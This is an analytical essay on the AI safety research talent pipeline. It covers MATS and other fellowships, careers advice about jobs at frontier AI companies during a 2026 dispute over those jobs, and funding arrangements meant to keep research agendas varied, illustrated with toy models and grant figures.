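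Clay argued that status adds to the effect. Research fellowships are the most visible sign of success for a newcomer, so thousands of people apply for them and very few write to organisations to offer other skills. Employers may reinforce the pattern. Clay imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other took an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay expected many employers to see the first as more committed to the mission, even if the second had given money to charity or started a local AI safety group.

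A commenter with long experience of hiring would also have chosen the first candidate, but for a different reason. The commenter wrote that a technical person can learn to manage adequately, but a manager without technical understanding cannot learn enough to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation until all of them dropped out. These are two people's experiences, and they apply mainly to managing technical work, since the director of an advocacy group has less need to judge experiments.

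The same commenter did not think commitment was hard to demonstrate, but partly supported Clay's argument by noting that employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. The commenter had hired four less conventional people, two or three of whom might have been rejected if the person reading their applications had not happened to recognise what was impressive about them. Research training can therefore give people an advantage when applying for other jobs simply because employers are familiar with it.

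More fellowships would not necessarily fix this. The commenter pointed out that policy already had a lot of training, and that nobody knew how to train strategic leaders. Another reader suggested that a weak junior researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time, while a weak operations hire can seriously damage an organisation. That would explain why organisations are reluctant to hire inexperienced operations staff, however many apply.

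Some programmes have since widened what they offer. ML4Good, which runs technical bootcamps, created a governance version, and MATS now has a track for founders and fieldbuilders. In November 2026 Larkin added two programmes that had grown out of the Generator Residency. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive is for technical people moving into policy. Both are for people who already have valuable experience, so they would not have helped Clay.

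### The case for founders

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* similarly argues that the field gives more prestige to researchers and prolific writers than to people who start organisations or bring others into the field, so potential founders go elsewhere and there are fewer jobs for the researchers the field trains. Kidd runs a training programme whose graduates need those jobs, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he is also well placed to see the shortage.

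How many jobs a founder adds depends on where the new organisation finds its senior staff. Suppose it recruits two senior researchers who could each supervise three juniors. If both already did so at other safety organisations, the field would have no more room for juniors than before. If one had been working alone and the other came from a technology company, the field would have room for six more. Founders therefore help most when they hire experienced people from outside the field or give supervisory roles to people in it who weren't supervising anyone.

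New organisations can also help the field change direction, because a founder does not have to persuade an existing employer to take up a new agenda. Hobbhahn and Hoogland both started organisations for their research soon after MATS. But an organisation founded for one agenda has staff to pay and funders who expect that work, so it may find the agenda harder to abandon than a single researcher would. Founding many organisations during a pivot could therefore speed up the change and later make it harder to reverse.

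### Safety jobs at AI companies

Many fellows have hoped to do safety research at a frontier AI company. When MATS asked its winter 2023-24 fellows where they wanted to work, they most often named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Few fellows seem to have joined frontier companies quickly. In its review of that cohort's extension, MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did so. One fellow took a technical job outside safety at such a company, and at least one who had hoped to work at a frontier company was unemployed. Others started or continued doctorates, and one co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. Fellows worried that leading companies wanted three to five years of engineering experience. But only half the fellows answered MATS's follow-up, and it would have missed anyone hired more than a few months after the extension.

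Some MATS alumni have since joined AI companies, including Panickssery and Treutlein, who both went to Anthropic. It is unclear how common this is, because MATS's figure for alumni working in the field does not separate AI companies from other employers.

MATS does describe a close connection between its Anthropic stream and future jobs. In this stream, a group of Anthropic researchers share one application and together supervise many projects, on subjects including control, scalable oversight, models' internals, security and the welfare of AI models. As in the megastream, mentors pitch projects and fellows try some out before starting on one. The researcher who pitched the project usually becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at key milestones. Fellows can pitch projects too.

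Many fellows in the Anthropic stream then get funding and mentorship to finish their work, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS says these fellows often go on to long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. It gives no numbers, and the description is meant to attract applicants. The claim is still plausible, because a fellow who spends the programme and an extension with Anthropic researchers has in effect had a long job trial there.

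Careers advice has been more cautious about these jobs than fellows' ambitions would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It ranks some jobs in safety research, governance and information security among the best available, partly because staff can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders. It advises against most other jobs at these companies unless the applicant strongly trusts the company. Jobs in sales, fundraising or building more capable models mainly help the company succeed, which may leave less time to make AI safe.

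Even safety work can speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, which probably attracted more investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall despite such effects, but notes that people disagree about which research does.

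The advice became a little more cautious between 2023 and 2024. 80,000 Hours originally wrote that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage. In a substantial update in August 2024, it changed "many" to "some" and said that influencing a company's culture or decisions should probably not be a major reason for joining. By then, several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support.

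In an older objection, a critic complained that the organisation's job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety when some looked more like lobbying or engineering support, and did not warn applicants about the companies' past behaviour. A newcomer who sees a job under that heading may reasonably assume that someone has judged the work to be good for safety.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

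Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, counted 159 million views of his post within days. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge in public attention, which grew as chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown.

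But Coxon had spent three years on pretraining rather than safety research. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. 80,000 Hours already considered scaling up models the work most likely to hasten dangerous AI, so his resignation was consistent with its advice. Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic's safety team was more of a challenge to the strategy of working on safety from inside AI companies.

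In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton was joining METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and argued that the public could not press for restraint while only the companies could see how fast AI was improving or whether they were losing control of it.

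Benton did not tell former colleagues to follow, but on 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement directly challenged the reputation that had made Anthropic attractive to many fellows.

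*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published a day later, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. 80,000 Hours discloses one such tie. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of both 80,000 Hours and MATS, and is married to Anthropic's president. This connection could make it harder to advise people against working at Anthropic. But it does not show that the advice is biased, and 80,000 Hours warns readers away from most jobs at these companies.

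People on both sides of this dispute can agree about the danger. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and managed Benton there, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Newton quotes him as putting the chance above 10% within the next decade and admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He still thought Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Hubinger and Benton disagree about where a worried researcher can do the most good.

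### The case for staying

The most detailed defence of joining a frontier company came ten months before Coxon resigned. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained leaving Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Carlsmith thought that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

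He took the job anyway. Frontier companies can do some useful things better than outsiders, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger or showing that a safety practice works. He guessed that the benefits of Anthropic's existence outweighed its contribution to the race, but he did not think the decision depended on this, because a particular person's safety work could be worthwhile even at a company that did harm overall.

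Carlsmith also didn't think that wanting to restrain AI development was a reason to work only outside the companies, because restraint gives researchers time that they have to use to make AI safe. Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has added that if the company slowed down alone, competitors would welcome it and find it easier to recruit. That is a reason for Anthropic not to stop by itself, but it is less relevant to whether an individual researcher would do more good at METR.

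Staff can also act together without resigning. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives. Their signatures matter partly because they work at the companies. The letter does not show that employees can make their own employer slow down.

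Carlsmith conceded several of the objections, including that Anthropic might already have too much of the field's talent, which risks groupthink and leaves the field exposed if the company goes wrong. He still decided to join because he thought the particular job there suited him better. He had agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI in his own name, except about his work for the company, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as much as he wanted.

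Carlsmith's plan to accept shares in Anthropic was more controversial. One reader asked why someone who might evaluate a model and find it too dangerous to release should stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real conflict of interest. He kept the shares for the time being, both for what he could donate and for his own security and freedom, but did not rule out giving them up later. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected their judgement, but a reader replied that people cannot observe everything that influences them.

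Carlsmith's safeguards would protect a new fellow less well. Before he joined Anthropic, he had spent almost seven years at a funder and published his views on AI risk, and he could expect to find other work. A fellow who goes straight from MATS to Anthropic may form many of their opinions there and know few people in the field who work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company and enough savings to resign, which is good advice but harder to follow in a first job.

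Whether leaving helps also depends on who takes over the work. Suppose a researcher does safety work worth 10 units a year at a company and could do work worth 6 at a non-profit that would otherwise leave the job empty. If the company replaced her with someone whose work was worth 7, her departure would raise the total from 10 to 13. If her replacement's work was worth only 2, the total would fall to 8.

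80,000 Hours thinks that many of the best safety jobs are hard to fill, which is a reason to stay in one. But a senior researcher who moved to a non-profit could also supervise junior researchers there, where supervisors are scarce. Bengio's advice may therefore be better for experienced staff than for people who have just finished training and could not supervise others.

The calculation also changes if many people leave together. Replacements would be harder to find, so the company would lose more safety work. But a mass departure might persuade its leaders or a government to act, which one resignation seldom does. If the work does harm, for example by making a reckless company look responsible, it is no defence to say that someone else would do it. As 80,000 Hours points out, a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate.

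### What programmes have changed since September

Neither 80,000 Hours, MATS nor any other major fellowship is known to have announced since September that it has changed its advice, job listings or mentor pool because of the dispute. Some of their recent material may look like a response but was already in place. By 2 September, a week before most people had heard of Coxon, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* was offering advice to staff at frontier companies and telling them that their influence "may disappear soon". It gave examples of people who had used that influence inside OpenAI and of people who had left, such as Jade Leung, who went to the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project.

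The main article on whether to take such a job was less up to date. In early September 80,000 Hours still used the 2024 version, which suggested that the companies might build highly powerful, general AI "in the next few decades". Its assessment of individual companies mostly described events from 2023 and 2024. 80,000 Hours warns in the article that it may become outdated quickly. Anyone choosing between Anthropic and METR in autumn 2026 needed a more recent comparison, which a website can publish much faster than MATS can train a cohort.

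Since then 80,000 Hours has put some effort into influencing AI development from outside the companies. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) wrote on 25 November that public pressure could probably do more than the AI companies, and that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence if that were truly its top priority. The piece is mainly for people who cannot work on AI full-time, so it does not change the advice to researchers. Training at the companies has not obviously shrunk either. Another addition to Larkin's list by early November was the Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months.

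Fellowships have had little time to respond to the dispute. MATS was already describing the Anthropic stream in May, months before the autumn cohort started. Applications for winter 2027 closed on 6 September, just before Coxon's resignation became widely known. The first cohort whose mentors MATS could choose knowing about the whole dispute starts on 1 June 2027. Most of its fellows will probably continue into an extension, so many will not look for permanent jobs until about March 2028.

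It is therefore too early to call the flow of fellows into AI companies lock-in. Lock-in also requires the reasons for a strategy to have weakened, and well-informed researchers such as Hubinger and Benton still disagree about whether they have. If many former fellows are still at Anthropic in 2028, the reason may be their shares, which often reward people for staying longer, rather than their training. Comparing them with safety researchers whom Anthropic hired by other routes would help to separate these explanations, because both groups would have much the same financial reasons to stay.

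## What programmes do to keep their intake varied, and what it costs

Careers advice and mentor selection are meant to steer newcomers towards an agenda if it looks better than the others on present evidence. Anyone sent elsewhere for the sake of variety will probably do less valuable work. Twenty researchers on one problem can also check each other's results and train their successors, while two people on an unpopular agenda may never finish anything useful.

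Short timelines strengthen the case against slow agendas, because research that needs eight years to produce results is worth very little if AGI arrives in five. MATS wants fellows in its new biosecurity track to do technical work that could realistically change outcomes within 6 to 12 months, which rules out most long-term projects.

But short timelines leave less time to recover from a mistake, which weakens the case for putting everyone on the same fast agenda. If programmes need 18 months to redirect newcomers, a wrong choice could use up half of the next three years but only 15% of the next ten. In 2023 MATS said that it was trying to get as many people working in parallel as was prudent, and that slower, more careful research would make more sense if timelines were longer. That is a reason to train many people soon, and they can work on different agendas.

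### A choice between two agendas

An invented example shows how far to take the case for concentration. Suppose that a field has two agendas, and that an agenda with a share *s* of the people produces *p*√*s*. The square root means that each additional person adds less than the one before. If *p* is 0.6 for the first agenda and 0.3 for the second, the field produces

0.6√*s* + 0.3√(1 − *s*)

where *s* is now the first agenda's share. The total is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either agenda. This happens when the shares are in the ratio 0.6² to 0.3², or 4 to 1, so the best split is 80/20. It produces 0.671, while an even split produces 0.636, or 5% less.

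Now suppose new evidence arrives after people have trained, and the two values turn out to be the other way round. The 80/20 split then produces only 0.537, 20% less than the field could have achieved. The even split still loses 5%, because it has the same number of people on each agenda. If the chance of a reversal is *r*, the 80/20 split loses 20% × *r* on average, so the even split is better once *r* is above about 26%.

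The best hedge is usually between the two. On average, the first agenda is worth 0.6 − 0.3*r* and the second 0.3 + 0.3*r*, and the best split is again the ratio of the squares of these values.

| Chance of reversal | Best split | Average loss with best split | Average loss with 80/20 | Average loss with even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80/20 | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 75/25 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
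| 26% | 66/34 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50/50 | 5.1% | 10.0% | 5.1% |

When a reversal is unlikely, hedging gains almost nothing. But newcomers are only part of a field, so a small change in the best split of the whole field can greatly change how newcomers should be divided. Suppose that 700 of a field's 1,000 researchers already work on the first agenda and 300 newcomers arrive. With no chance of a reversal, all 300 should join the first agenda, which would still have slightly less than 80% of the field. With a 10% chance, about 274 should join it, and with a 26% chance, only about 153 should, or half the intake.

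These results depend on how much each additional person is assumed to add. If each added as much as the one before, the best plan would put everyone on the first agenda, and an even split would not beat it until the chance of a reversal reached 50%. If an agenda needed at least ten people to produce anything, sending it three people would waste them.

The example also assumes that nobody moves after the reversal. If people can change agenda within a few months, as many of Nanda's fellows did with their mentor, the loss from a bad split is temporary and the field has less need to hedge. The case for variety is therefore strongest where retraining is slow or where an agenda would lose its last supervisors.

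### New tracks at MATS

In autumn 2026 MATS ran two new tracks, one for founding and field-building and one for biosecurity. It added the biosecurity track because AI's ability to do biological design and help people with laboratory work was improving faster than existing defences could adapt. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says that AI safety has more promising ideas than managers to carry them out, and more money than organisations can spend.

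Both tracks offer work that a typical research fellowship would not. One biosecurity stream studies how to stockpile protective equipment against engineered pathogens. In the founding track, Eleos AI Research, a non-profit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, wants generalists who can run events.

MATS does not publish the number of fellows in each track, but its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the streams for winter 2027, some of them under more than one track.

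| Track | Named streams | Also listed under another track |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | 13 |
| Policy and governance | 11 | 3 |
| Biosecurity | 9 | 7 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 | 3 |
| Theory | 6 | 4 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 | 3 |
| Systems security | 4 | 2 |

Of the 56 different streams, 34 are at least partly empirical. All seven shared biosecurity streams also appear under the empirical track, so the new biosecurity track widens the range of problems more than the range of methods. It still gives biologists an obvious way to apply. The founding track is smaller but more distinct, since only one of its six streams is also empirical. Streams differ greatly in size, so these counts are only a rough guide to where fellows go.

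When raising money for 2026, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so ten more places would have cost about $408,000. The cost per fellow is probably higher now, because MATS has raised the monthly stipend from $5,000 for autumn 2026 to $6,400 for winter 2027. If a new track takes places from existing ones instead, it costs little extra money, but the field loses the work that fellows in those places would have done. Neither track has had time to produce results showing whether the exchange was worthwhile.

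### Programmes for less common approaches

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly PIBBSS, looks for people whom a machine-learning fellowship might miss. Its three-month fellowship is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, who apply ideas from their own field to AI safety. PrincInt planned about 20 places for its first winter cohort, which started in Cape Town in November 2026. That is about a sixth the size of MATS's summer cohort.

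Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* describes three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the fellowship. If they paid for a single cohort of 20, each place cost about $84,000, roughly twice Kidd's figure. But Kidd estimated the cost of adding one fellow to a programme that already had offices and staff, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

The fellowship has more than 73 alumni, and PIBBSS says some have gone to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google. PIBBSS does not say how many stayed in AI safety or kept using the approach they brought with them. One 2024 fellow, Agustín Martinez Suñé, combined automated planning with language models to give measurable safety guarantees for AI agents, and received an informal offer of a postdoctoral job. However, his was a computer science project and not especially far from the mainstream.

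The clearest sign that PrincInt adds variety comes from its longer affiliate programme. In a funding application, PIBBSS credited its alumni with founding Simplex, a research organisation that uses ideas from physics and computational neuroscience to study neural networks. Simplex's founders, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, now have their own MATS stream, under both theory and empirical research. A small programme can therefore widen the choice of mentors at a much larger one, although applicants for funding naturally mention their successes.

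Less common methods can also serve a popular agenda. In 2026 PrincInt advertised postdoctoral jobs on the mathematical foundations of interpretability, including an approach borrowed from the physics of systems at different scales. This work could be valuable if current interpretability methods fail, but it would help little if interpretability as a whole failed.

### Longer residencies

Fellows mostly choose from what mentors offer, so a programme can also add variety by paying experienced researchers to set their own direction. The MATS Residency will fund up to 30 people a year to do this, for 6 to 24 months each. Its three tracks are Bridge, for people moving from other fields; Anchor, a two-year research job; and Incubation, for people starting a new agenda or organisation. MATS says that residents can take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes".

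Larkin lists the pay as $155,000 to $285,000 a year. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 per fellow, one resident's annual pay would cover about four to seven more fellows. Employing 30 residents for a year would cost $4.7–8.6 million before research expenses, or roughly a fifth to two fifths of MATS's cash donations in 2025. The cost looks more reasonable per week of research, since a fellow costs $3,400 to $4,100 a week over 10 to 12 weeks and a resident costs about $3,000 to $5,500 a week in pay. The main drawback of the residency is that the same money could train more people.

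Freedom to choose does not guarantee variety, since 30 independent researchers might all choose the most popular agenda. Only Incubation excludes people who want to extend an existing agenda. Larkin also lists staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and two government institutes among the residency's advisors, and residents might reasonably want to impress possible employers. MATS planned to make its first offers in late December 2026, with residents starting in early 2027. It could then publish how many work on something that no MATS stream covers.

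### Reserved places

The diversity band lets MATS staff accept some mentors whom MATS's advisors rate less highly, but staff decide each time how much to use it. Reserving a share of places would protect out-of-favour agendas more reliably. No major fellowship is known to have reserved places for them, but one funder has tried something similar with grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how 12 evaluators helped Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, distribute money. Six worked in a main track, three in a "freedom" track and three in a "fairness" track. Each evaluator estimated how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn estimated how valuable it would be to let each evaluator allocate more. Software combined these estimates into recommended grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

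| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average of all evaluators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

PIBBSS would have received almost nothing from the main track alone. The fund treated the average of all the evaluators' judgements as an additional evaluator, and this average allocated PIBBSS no money. Averaging can therefore leave an applicant unfunded even when a minority of evaluators strongly supports it, and giving that minority its own budget can prevent this. But most of PIBBSS's total was a promise to match other people's donations, so it still had to persuade someone else to give.

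The fund had expected recommendations in the freedom track to total $2–4 million, but they totalled $14 million. Evaluators often crossed the boundaries between tracks, which suggests that separate judges mattered more than separate subjects. The drawback is that three people gained a great deal of influence. The fund kept all three tracks in 2026, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

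A fellowship could copy this on a small scale. MATS might let a second panel of people who disagree with the main panel choose mentors for 12 of its 120 places. Those places cost about $490,000 at Kidd's figure. The field loses part of the value of 12 fellows' work if the main panel's judgement is better, but if that panel is wrong about an agenda, the field keeps a few people who can supervise others when opinion changes.

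Donors can also reserve places by paying for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes its support for a cooperative AI track at PIBBSS and for researchers on the same subject at MATS. In January 2025 the foundation gave MATS $68,294, enough for one or two additional fellows. Such funding protects only agendas that still have a committed donor.

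### Conditions, later choices and records

80,000 Hours has not publicly committed to conditions for reversing its focus on AI, but conditions would be easier to write for a single research agenda. A programme could announce that it will halve the places for work on a technique if simpler methods match it in two independent tests. Sparse autoencoders would probably have met that condition in 2025. The rule should cover the technique, not the whole agenda, because interpretability remained useful after sparse autoencoders disappointed. A published rule gives researchers an incentive to choose tests their method will pass, so someone else should choose the tests.

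Many streams already let fellows choose their agenda later. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the Anthropic stream's trial week, and BlueDot's founding stream gives fellows one or two weeks to decide what to build. One week of a ten-week programme is a small amount of time to spend avoiding an unsuitable project.

But a week is far too short to learn whether an agenda will still look promising in a year, even if it is long enough to learn whether a project is practical. Fellows could choose again about three months later, before the extension, with other streams among the options, though most would probably stay with an unfinished project. MATS could make moving easier by guaranteeing a few extension places to fellows who find a mentor in another agenda, even if they have no results in it yet.

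Keeping better records would take the fewest resources. The published analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey doesn't cover agendas, and some of its employer data looks unreliable. It lists 94% of 18 respondents from the most recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies, so the categories must overlap or contain errors.

If the MATS alumni survey also asked what people worked on at MATS and what they work on now, it would show how often they change agenda. MATS has trained more than 630 researchers, and for those who don't answer the survey, it could often find this information in their papers. Keeping these records would not make the intake more varied, but a programme that knew how easily its alumni changed agenda could judge how much hedging it needed.

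### Shared funders and mentors

Having many programmes offers more protection than having one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three programmes each have a 20% chance of overlooking a promising agenda. If they judge independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three rely on the same advisors, that chance could be as high as 20%.

The programmes share funders. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which supply nearly all of MATS's money, also pay for much of the PIBBSS fellowship. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship* (2025) describes a $350,000 grant for a summer programme. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants made under Coefficient Giving's former name, includes $140,382 for ML4Good's bootcamps and $1,557,000 for Timaeus, the organisation that Hoogland runs.

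Programmes that share a funder can still differ. The same funder supports MATS, whose streams are mostly empirical, and PIBBSS, a fellowship for evolutionary biologists. But if that funder lost interest in training, or decided that unusual approaches were no longer worth the money, several programmes would shrink at the same time.

Programmes may be becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026 partly from best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Its share of the listed funders' total would still fall from nearly three quarters to a little over half. Most of the other growth comes from Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, and the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so programmes that took its money would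 rely less on Coefficient Giving but would have a different conflict of interest.

Shared mentors are more likely to make programmes alike, because mentors decide what fellows work on. In August 2026 the London fellowship Pivotal began its first biodefence programme, with mentors from Coefficient Giving and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Both organisations also supply mentors to MATS. The MATS listing *Evan Fields* describes several pathogen-detection projects that a SecureBio researcher offers to fellows, and says that one of them will probably already be under way in a parallel fellowship. A second fellow might improve that project, but would not add a different one to the field.

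Coefficient Giving also trains future funders through the programme it pays for. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers on a team that gave over $150 million in 2025. They investigate grants and help plan future calls for proposals. Fellows may bring new opinions to the team, but the people who will teach them to judge research already decide much of what the field can afford.

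Programmes could measure how much variety they add by looking at cases where they disagree. Kidd already sends other fellowships the names of good mentors whom MATS has rejected. Those fellowships could record how many of these mentors they accept, and on which agendas, and compare the results with MATS's own mix. If the accepted mentors mostly worked on agendas MATS already favours, the other programmes would be adding places but very little variety.
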